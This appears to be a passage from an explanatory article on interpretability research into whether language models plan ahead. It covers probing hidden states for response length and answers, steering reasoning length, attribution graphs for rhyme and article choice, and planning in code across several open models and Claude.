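1. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of a children's story and asked it to continue with one sentence that introduces a new animal. They saved the hidden states at the end of the prompt, at every layer, before the model had written anything.
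2. The model wrote its continuation. It always took the most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one response.
3. The researchers labelled the response with the animal it contained.
4. They repeated this for many prompts and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the label from the saved hidden states. They used 60% of the prompts for training and another 20% to choose the best layer and the best size of probe.
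5. They tested the probe on the remaining 20%, which it had never seen.

Let h(x) be the hidden state at the end of prompt x, y the response, and g(y) the response's label. The probe is a function f trained so that f(h(x)) is close to g(y). It receives h(x) but none of the text of y.

Dong and colleagues did this for six attributes, chosen so that the first token of the response would not give them away.

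| Attribute | What the prompt asks for | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | An answer to an ordinary request | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | A maths solution in numbered steps | Number of steps |
| Story character | A sentence that introduces an animal | One of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | A short explanation, then a choice | One of five options |
| Answer confidence | An analysis of a hard question, then a choice | Whether the choice is correct |
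| Factual consistency | A discussion of a claim, then a verdict on it | Whether the verdict matches the truth |

Dong and colleagues used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. None was a reasoning model. The probes' predictions of response length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the fine-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. For the other four attributes, the probes beat chance in both. They infer that models acquire information about content during pretraining, while information about structure needs fine-tuning as well. However, fine-tuning was not the only difference between the two groups, because the base models had worked examples in their prompts and the fine-tuned models did not.

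Small probes were enough, as accuracy stopped improving once the probe's hidden layer had between 8 and 32 units, depending on the attribute. A probe this small can only pick up information that is already in a fairly accessible form, while a large one could compute much of the prediction itself. Within a model family, larger language models gave better results than smaller ones in tests up to 72 billion parameters, but size did not predict results across families.

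A probe can also succeed by learning the quirks of one dataset. To check for this, Dong and colleagues trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another, for example training on school-level maths problems and testing on harder competition problems. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. That rules out shortcuts specific to one dataset, but not those that both share. For instance, longer maths problems may tend to need more steps in both datasets.

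The "answer confidence" label records whether the model's answer is right, not how sure the model is. No ordinary model plans to answer a medical question wrongly, so a probe that predicts mistakes is presumably detecting signs that the question is hard or that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Such a probe is useful for catching errors early, but what it detects is hard to describe as a plan.

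Dong and colleagues also measured the probes' accuracy throughout the response for the story animal and for answer confidence. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again toward the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally settles the details. However, they trained these probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt. Accuracy could have dropped in the middle of the response because the model stores the same information in a different form there, rather than because the information faded. Training a new probe for each position would help distinguish these explanations.

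In a further experiment, Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did far better than either. The researchers conclude that the hidden states contain more information about the response than the model can report. Part of the gap may arise because the probes were trained on many responses of known length, while the models had to guess in a unit that people rarely use.

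### How long a model will reason

For reasoning models, an obvious property to predict is the length of the chain of thought, which can run from a few hundred tokens to more than ten thousand. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tried this with QwQ-32B and with four smaller or similar-sized models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek R1. The questions came from MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The researchers took the hidden state at the marker that opens the chain of thought and fitted a linear formula:

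predicted length = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state. The fitting procedure set the weights w and the constant b to make the squared error small, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising the training questions.

On new questions, the predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of more than 0.8 in models of every size. Sheng and colleagues highlight an example where it was 0.84, which means the probe accounted for about 71% of the variation in length (0.84² ≈ 0.71). The probe also predicted longer responses to everyday questions that the researchers had altered with an attack meant to make models overthink, so something it had learned from mathematics carried over to other kinds of question.

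They then examined how the models store this information. They averaged the hidden states for each level of difficulty and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the other four. The resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Some of this similarity comes from subtracting the same average each time. The vectors also grew longer as the questions became harder, roughly in line with the extra reasoning the models did.

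To find out whether the direction affects the reasoning, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors into one, r, and steered with it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + λ × r

λ sets how strongly the direction is added, and a negative value subtracts it. A later version of *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* includes results on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

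| Model | λ = −0.2 | No steering | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15.4%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17.4%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

Subtracting the direction shortened the reasoning in all four models. Adding it lengthened the reasoning in three but shortened it in the 14-billion-parameter model. Under strong subtraction, three of the models scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because many of their responses no longer contained a usable answer.

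The shortening can be harmless on easy questions. Given the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model normally paired the terms, reached −50, and then checked it by several other methods, which took 2,253 tokens. With steering, it paired the terms and answered −50 straight away.

Much of the effect seems to come from the marker that ends the chain of thought. Adding the direction makes this marker less likely at each step, so the model reasons for longer. It also slightly raises the scores of words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which often introduce a second look at the problem. When Sheng and colleagues directly doubled the marker's score in the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning on a set of MATH questions shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the final answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. They conclude that the marker's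 score is a result of planning, not its cause. The experiment shows that the direction affects more than one token, but it doesn't show that the model had chosen a length in advance.

The steering experiment doesn't show whether the model settles on a length at the start, because it added the direction at every layer and position throughout the response. At each token, this makes the model less likely to stop, which would lengthen the text whether or not the model had planned its length. A more direct test of a plan would change the hidden states only before the first token of reasoning.

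The direction may simply represent difficulty, since Sheng and colleagues built it from hard and easy questions. A model that keeps treating a question as hard will keep checking its work and so write more, even if it never had a target length.

### Answers that appear only at the end

These results suggest that a model contains some information about its response from the beginning. Yet on many problems models do much better when they write out their steps, which would be strange if they already had the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* tries to reconcile the two observations with a probe called Tele-Lens. The probe passes a hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers trained versions to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning,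 and applied them throughout the chain of thought.

The researchers used twelve tasks, including artificial puzzles, mathematics, logic and general knowledge, each with a small set of possible answers. For example, they turned most of the maths problems into multiple-choice questions. They tested Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on the same tasks with GRPO. The smaller model learned to write chains of thought of a little over 1,000 characters, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B. Because it was well trained on the tasks and reasoned about them directly, the researchers treated its results as an upper limit on how much planning to expect.

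The clearest result came from Parity. In one example, the model must decide whether a string of 41 digits contains an even or odd number of 2s (there are 18, so the answer is even). It goes through the digits in order, keeping a running count. With one digit left, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, close to chance. Immediately after the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the model trained with GRPO and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The last digit was in the prompt from the start, so the model could have had the answer one step earlier by combining that digit with the running count, but the probe showed no sign that it had.

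A puzzle called Cycle gave a similar result. The prompt lists one-way connections between points, which form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model must say whether a path leads from one given point to another. The probe could identify the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or a full loop.

### Why long calculations resist planning

The fixed number of layers is one reason to expect this. A single pass can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps, but when the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can use it from the first layer. The hidden states can therefore hold at most what the model has worked out so far, plus the further steps that fit into one pass. If the problem is long, they won't contain the final answer until the model is close to it.

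Parity is a slightly awkward example because it has a shortcut. A network could combine the digits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 41 digits, this takes six rounds instead of 41. Parity is outside AC⁰, the class that limits transformers without a chain of thought, so no single transformer can solve it for inputs of every length in one pass. But the model trained with GRPO has 28 layers, which might in principle be enough for 41 digits. In practice, models scored close to chance on Parity when they had to answer without reasoning, so they had evidently not learned the shortcut in training.

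Partial work on Parity also gives no hint of the answer. Someone who has counted 40 of the 41 digits is still guessing, because the last digit can reverse the answer. Most questions aren't like this. For example, one question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. Even a vague grasp of the question favours "populated areas" over "the desert". Chance-level results on Parity therefore show that models don't finish long calculations in advance, but they are weak evidence about whether models form early impressions of easier questions.

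On CommonsenseQA and on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, the probe predicted the final answer fairly well within the first few tokens of reasoning. On nearly all the tasks, though, this early prediction was less accurate than the answer the same model gave when it had to reply without reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* concludes that the early signal is a rough impression from pattern matching, not the result of reasoning the model has already done internally.

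That seems plausible, although a probe can miss information that is there. If the model can produce a better answer in a single pass when it has to, a shortage of layers cannot explain why the early hidden states contain a worse one. The model may not work out an answer yet when it is about to begin a long chain of thought.

The early signal was still useful. When the probe was very confident, the researchers stopped the chain of thought after five tokens and had the model answer directly. Under a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the Parity questions. Its accuracy across all tasks fell by an average of only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was small partly because the model skipped its reasoning in only 2.8% of cases on average, but those cases were also sensible ones to skip.

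Accuracy in predicting particular words fell much faster. In the model trained with GRPO, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often for later tokens. The exceptions were tasks such as Parity and Cycle, in which the reasoning follows a regular format.

Predictions of length were unreliable on most tasks. They worked on Parity and on Subsum, a puzzle about choosing numbers from a list, because the length of the question predicts the length of the reasoning in both. The probe did badly on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on the distance between the two points rather than the length of the question.

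This appears to contradict the correlations above 0.8 that Sheng and colleagues found. The choice of questions may explain the difference. MATH questions range from easy to very hard, so a probe that detects difficulty can rank them fairly well by how much reasoning they will take. CommonsenseQA questions are short and similar, and the length of the reasoning may depend more on which steps the model happens to take.

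### Readable is not the same as planned

The hidden states at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, so a probe can predict from them only what the prompt already makes predictable for that model. Sheng and colleagues had each model answer every question eight times, choosing tokens with some randomness. The eight chains of thought could differ in length, but they all began from the same hidden states, so no probe on those states could have distinguished them.

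This makes it hard to distinguish a decision from the circumstances that lead to it. If a story opens in a park, a squirrel is a likely character. A probe that predicts "squirrel" might be detecting the model's choice, or it might be detecting "park" and relying on a learned association between the two words. A useful check would be to compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the words of the prompt. If the classifier did as well, the probe's success would be little evidence of planning.

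A probe's success is more informative when the property it predicts takes substantial computation. In Parity, the prompt determines the answer, but the probe could not predict it because the model had not yet counted. If a probe could predict the answer to such a problem before the model began to write, that would be good evidence that the model had worked it out internally. Predicting a story's animal or a question's difficulty is weaker evidence, since both may be easy to infer from the prompt.

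Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that accurate predictions of later words don't establish planning. They describe a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could learn to predict 6, 8, 10 and many later numbers from the hidden state at 4. But the model adds two each time, so it only needs to represent the next number, and the probe computes the rest. The predictable reasoning on Parity could be a similar case. A probe may predict words several tokens ahead because the model is following a fixed format, even though the hidden state contains no information about the answer.

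Hanna and Ameisen also stress that a model may never use what a probe finds. Dong and colleagues left open whether the representations they found influence the response, and Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They used the same kind of prompt with 1,000 opening sentences and kept the stories in which the model introduced one of its four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, their probes scored 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, about as well as the original probes. Scores were near 0.6 for two of the newer Qwen3 models and below 0.5 for the others.

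They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the hidden states at every layer of the first prompt's last position with those from the second, and let the model continue. If the model had stored its choice of animal there, it should have introduced the second story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and in most cases the animal did not change.

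So the information the probe found at the end of the prompt usually did not determine the animal. Perhaps the model chose the animal later, using the opening sentence, which the swap had left in place. This would also explain why the probe worked, since the same sentence would influence both the hidden state and the choice.

The experiment has limits. If a model stores a plan across several positions, replacing one of them would not be enough. The swap also worked better in Llama-3-8B, the only model both groups tested, than in the other models. But Hanna and Ameisen give another reason to doubt that the models were planning. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals. They did nothing to prepare for "fox", so there was no sign of backward planning either.

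### How far ahead the hidden states reach

The planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the hidden states carry usable information, therefore depends on what is being predicted. It is a few tokens for the exact wording of ordinary reasoning and about one step for the result of a long calculation. It can extend over the whole response for the difficulty of a question, the rough length of the reasoning on a varied set of problems, or the likely answer to an easy question. The optimistic and sceptical studies mostly measured different things, and their results are consistent if a model can make a quick, rough estimate from the prompt but has to write out its steps to get a precise result.

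In the earlier example of counting the divisors of 360, the hidden states before the first token probably indicate a routine problem with a short solution. They may also favour factorising. It is harder to guess whether they already contain the answer, 24, but a probe could test this. The calculation has only a few steps, so a large model might complete it in one pass or recall the answer from training.

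It is less certain that models use this early information to guide what they write. The steering experiments on length are the best evidence that they do, but those experiments changed the hidden states throughout the response. When the story experiment changed them only at the end of the prompt, the model usually continued as before. None of these experiments isolated the representation of a particular later word and tested whether the model was writing toward it.

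## Does the model choose its words to reach a later one?

Sometimes it does. Researchers have found features in a model that represent a word it has not yet written, and changing those features altered both that word and the words leading up to it. The clearest cases span a short distance, such as from an article to its noun or across a single line of verse. Beyond that, the evidence is mixed, and two studies that tested some of the same open models disagree about whether the models prepare for their rhymes.

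### A test with two conditions

A model might finish the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The correct article depends on the noun that follows, since "accountant" takes "an" and "bookkeeper" takes "a". A model that plans would choose "accountant" first and write "an" because of it, whereas one that improvises would probably write "a", the more common article, and then choose a noun that fits.

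Hanna and Ameisen use this example to illustrate the two conditions for a latent plan. An internal representation of "accountant" must cause the model to write that noun (forward planning) and the "an" before it (backward planning). Removing the representation when the model has reached "is" should therefore change both the article and the noun.

Many cases of forward planning involve no backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so it didn't use its early representation of Austin to choose that word.

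*What's the plan?* also requires that the words in between make the target more likely. This matters because almost any large change to a hidden state will alter the wording, whether or not the new words suit the new ending. The studies differ mainly in how they measure whether the words suit the ending.

### Finding a word inside a model

The hidden state at "is" contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them is labelled "accountant". The individual units in a model's MLP layers are not much help either, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to do the same job as an MLP layer with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. For a layer with input h, it computes

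z = f(A h + b)

predicted output = D z + c

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and f sets the weak ones to zero. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to bring the predicted output close to the layer's real output, with a penalty for using many features at once. Because only a few features can be active on any token, each one tends to stand for something fairly specific. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and listing the tokens it makes more likely.

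Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use such features to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrived at one particular token. They substitute the features for the MLP layers, copy the original model's attention patterns for the prompt, and add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With all of this fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, to which every earlier feature contributes

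strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The graph shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so software removes the less important ones and researchers group similar features by hand. In Hanna and Ameisen's graph for the accountant sentence, features for accounting feed into features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn feed into features that promote the article "an".

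An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, because the corrected version gives the same output as the original on that prompt but may compute it differently. Without corrections, the largest set of features for an 18-layer test model matched the model's most likely next token only half the time, on a sample that left out the easiest tokens. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain the attention patterns too. To check a graph, researchers steer the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

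### Rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In the graph for the carrot couplet, "rabbit" traces back to the newline token after the first line. At that token, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The model therefore represented candidate rhymes before it wrote any of the second line.

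The "rabbit" features also influenced a word in the middle of the line. The model's usual line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and at "like" the graph showed the "rabbit" features promoting other features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has a different last word and no comparison. One representation therefore affected both the last word and the words leading up to it, as the test requires.

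In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", found in a different poem. They tried this at different positions, one at a time, and it affected the final word only when they did it at the newline. This suggests that the model chooses the word there and uses that choice later.

Across a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Some of the new lines suit their endings well. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Other lines are more awkward, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% counts only endings, so it measures forward planning, and the evidence that earlier words adapt to the ending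 comes from individual examples. One line the researchers list as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal more than the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. Across all the behaviours they studied, the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They call these examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The carrot couplet is good evidence that Haiku can plan a line of verse, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so.

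Haiku is also a closed model, so other groups cannot repeat the experiment on it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building attribution graphs on open models. Several groups have since looked for planning in open models, using attribution graphs or simpler methods.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested sentences like the accountant example on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the sentences that called for it. This is weak evidence of planning, because a model that always wrote "a" would get all of those right, and the two smallest models did always write "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes wrote "an" when the noun required it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time.

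The smaller models did not fail simply because they couldn't work out the answers. In a similar task, the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" calls for "is" because only one dog remains. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To find out whether the upcoming noun affects the article, the researchers looked for features that were active at "is" and represented that noun. On sentences that a model had got right, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. On sentences it had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve the results.

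Strengthening the noun's features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have a connection from the noun to the article. When they wrongly write "a", far fewer of the noun's features are active than when they correctly write "an".

Two less interesting explanations are possible. The output of the "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, without any mechanism that selects an article to match the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun's features while holding all the others at their usual values. The effects were much weaker, and strengthening the noun's features hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through other features, including those that promote "a" or "an". Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single expression that takes more than one token. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is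 much less plausible for "is 1", where they found the same behaviour.

The accountant example therefore meets both conditions, but over about the shortest distance possible, because the later word comes immediately after the one it influences. A Spanish version, in which the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", was less successful.

Even models with billions of parameters struggle with this kind of planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to learn it, since the model receives the correct "an" even when it predicted "a". They add that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

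### Rhyme in open models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which finished it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found one group of features for sounds and another for compulsion, which was active on phrases like "had to grab" and "must". Features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the final position, so the model seems not to have combined sound and meaning until then.

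Hanna and Ameisen found something slightly more organised in Qwen3. They had the models complete couplets from 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed fully about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound. One of its couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". According to the attribution graph, the model began the second line with little reference to the rhyme. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought forward features for the "-ayed" sound, which eventually led to "laid".

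The researchers then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its sound by −3 and added those for another sound at seven times their normal strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is reasonable given that they rhymed only about 60% of the time without interference. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

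Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, so the researchers tested whether the new words suited the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then steered the model toward the new rhyme as it filled in each missing word. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. The steered wording apparently prepared for the new rhyme no better than the original wording did, and they concluded that the model did little backward planning.

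The models did some preparation over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific rhyme word a few tokens early. A feature for "night", for example, could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers added such features as the models continued simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but it was still uncommon and depended on how strongly the researchers steered.

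### A simpler method and a more positive result

*What's the plan?* covers far more models, 23 in all, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Its method needs no transcoder. The researchers collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and used most of them to compute steering vectors:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for lines with the new sound − average for lines with the old sound)

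They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and then let the model write the second line normally. Almost all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering. For example, without steering, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

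A change of rhyme is weak evidence of planning by itself, because steering on the last word of the first line is a little like editing the prompt. If the model treats "wing" as though it ended in "-ight", it will favor an "-ight" rhyme even if it chooses the rhyme only at the end of the second line.

The paper's other test is more informative. Suppose the model has written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with nothing to show that it comes from a poem. If the rhyme had affected only the last word, this fragment should lead to "-ick" words no more often than chance. In every model, the original rhyme sound came back more often than chance. When the researchers ran the test on steered lines, the new rhyme sound came back about as often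 as the original sound had in the unsteered ones. So the words before the rhyme do seem to make it more likely.

Subject matter may account for part of this. A first line that ends in "pain" is probably about something painful, and a second line on the same subject might suggest "rain" or "in vain" because of their meaning. Steering reduces this problem because it leaves the wording of the first line unchanged. But the steering vector is an average over lines that end in particular words, so it could carry some of those words' meaning as well as their sound.

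The same researchers ran a version of the accountant test with 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". At the end of a question whose answer was one noun, they steered the model toward the other. In all 23 models, steering toward a noun that takes "a" made "an" less common and "a" more common. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that only the largest of their models chose "an" reliably, because a one-billion-parameter model can use "an" somewhat more often before the right nouns and still get many of them wrong.

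### Why the two studies disagree about rhyme

Both studies tested Qwen3 models on couplets. *What's the plan?* reports backward planning in all of these models, but Hanna and Ameisen report very little. The studies differ mainly in how they steered the models and how they decided whether a line suited its ending.

| | *What’s the plan?* | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | The hidden state as a whole, by adding an average difference | Selected features for rhyme sounds |
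| First line visible when the model fills in the last word | No | Yes |
| Steering active when the model fills in the last word | No | Yes, in the main comparison |
| Standard for a good fit | New rhyme more common than chance | New rhyme more common than after the original line |

The difference in steering may matter because Hanna and Ameisen selected features with an automatic rule that misses a fair number of rhyme features. Some of the old rhyme probably remained in the hidden state, so both the old and new rhymes may have influenced the line. The average difference used in *What's the plan?* captures anything that distinguishes the two groups of lines, whether or not a transcoder has a feature for it.

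The standard for a good fit probably matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words "Soaring above bathed in a golden" raise the chance of an "-ight" word from 5% to 20% when the model sees them alone. *What's the plan?* would count this as backward planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model also sees the first line, whose rhyme favors one ending, while steering strongly favors another. These two influences could easily mask the modest effect of "bathed in a golden".

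Hanna and Ameisen's stricter comparison is still reasonable, because if the original line accommodates the new rhyme equally well, changing the wording did not help the model reach it. When they repeated the comparison without steering, the lines written under steering led back to the original rhyme only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. This might mean the new wording suited the old rhyme less well. However, they had kept only couplets that the model originally rhymed correctly, which raises the figure for the original lines.

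The two accounts agree more closely on timing. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers who ran the regeneration test identified two attention heads (units within an attention layer) that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. The heads attend to the first line's ending throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice only toward its end. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs also show the rhyme arriving late, and their clearest examples of preparation are phrases of a few words. A model that began to prepare two or three words before the rhyme would do well when the researchers remove only the last word, but it would show little sign of having planned the whole line.

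### Information the model has but does not use

In most couplets, the first line already contains the word that the second line has to rhyme with. The model can attend to "fright" when it produces the rhyme, so it has no obvious need to store a plan anywhere else. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the last word of the first line with the newline after it in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

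Researchers first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest models of each family, a probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line, even though the target was on average eight tokens away. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common tokens. By this measure, many models seem to prepare a rhyme at the newline.

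Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use that information. They ran each model on pairs of prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and copied hidden states from the second run into the first. If the model relies on the copied state, it should continue the first prompt with a rhyme for "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often this worked when they replaced the states at one position in every layer.

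| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word | New rhyme after replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. When the researchers replaced one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers, and the newline mattered instead from around layer 30. They traced this transfer largely to five attention heads. In the other models, a probe could detect the rhyme at the newline, but changing it there had almost no effect. *What's the plan?* found much the same pattern with steering, which worked well at the newline only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

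This makes the last-word results harder to interpret as evidence of planning, because in most models the rhyme still seems to depend directly on a word in the prompt. It doesn't rule planning out, because if the model can use both the newline and the last word at later positions, replacing only one may leave enough of the original rhyme for the model to recover it. The experiment is also small, with 100 completions per figure from five pairs of lines. Because the prompts included the opening of the second line, such as "and hoped that", Ma and Rui tested what the rhyme depends on, not whether the model prepares for it from the start of the line.

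### Planning in code

In verse, the form roughly determines where the target word will go, but programs usually have no such fixed endpoint. Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the other 36 fit neither label.

One exercise asks for a function that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the solution has to refer to the second item as 1. After naming the list, the model can either write a comma and specify the second item, or close the bracket and accept Python's default order. A feature that promotes "1" was active at this point, eight tokens before the model wrote "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its tests.

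This fits the definition of planning, but the exercise mentions the second value, so the feature might represent that instruction rather than the coming "1". Suppressing it would then remove the model's information about what to sort by, with the same result. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens a feature promotes are an imperfect guide to its meaning. Some features passed their test even though only one of the ten tokens each promoted most appeared later and the others looked unrelated to the task.

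The base version of the model solved all 11 exercises on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it planned. The base model sometimes failed even when it had planned. On an exercise about tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, it had features for the "2" in the last bracket, but also for a minus sign from the wrong formula that it went on to write. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. This is unusually good evidence that a model can have competing targets.

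### Evidence from more recent work on Claude

Most of these open models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, and planning generally became more common with size. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, studies representations that Claude is ready to put into words. Anthropic calls this set the J-space and reports that it causally affects performance on some reasoning tasks. For example, once the J-space contains "France", Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls "higher-order cognitive functions".

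A plan would need a concept like this one, which the model has not written and can use for several purposes. But "France" here is a step toward an answer, as "Texas" is toward "Austin", and not a later word that shapes the ones before it. The finding makes planning in Claude more plausible but does not test for it directly.

Claude also kept its grammar when it could not use the J-space. In the accountant example, choosing "an" is a matter of grammar, but it depends on a noun that has not been written yet. If Claude can still choose the correct article without the J-space, it must use other representations for this kind of short-range planning. Researchers could test whether it can by giving it Hanna and Ameisen's sentences while the J-space is unavailable.

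### From a planned word to a planned response

Some plans in these experiments extend to the next word, others to the end of a line, and those in the sorting exercise about eight tokens ahead. None of the experiments on articles, rhyme or code involved text as long as a reasoning model's chain of thought.

Planning a longer response would also be a different kind of task. In a couplet, the first line determines the sound of the rhyming word and the form determines its position. To plan a proof, a model would have to choose its own intermediate results, put them in order and revise them if one failed. A model that makes short plans doesn't necessarily make long ones. It could write twenty couplets, choosing each rhyme at the start of its line, without planning how the poem would end.

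The mechanisms researchers have found also seem specific to particular tasks. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in the training text and matter most to the loss. A model that plans its rhymes may therefore be unable to plan an argument.

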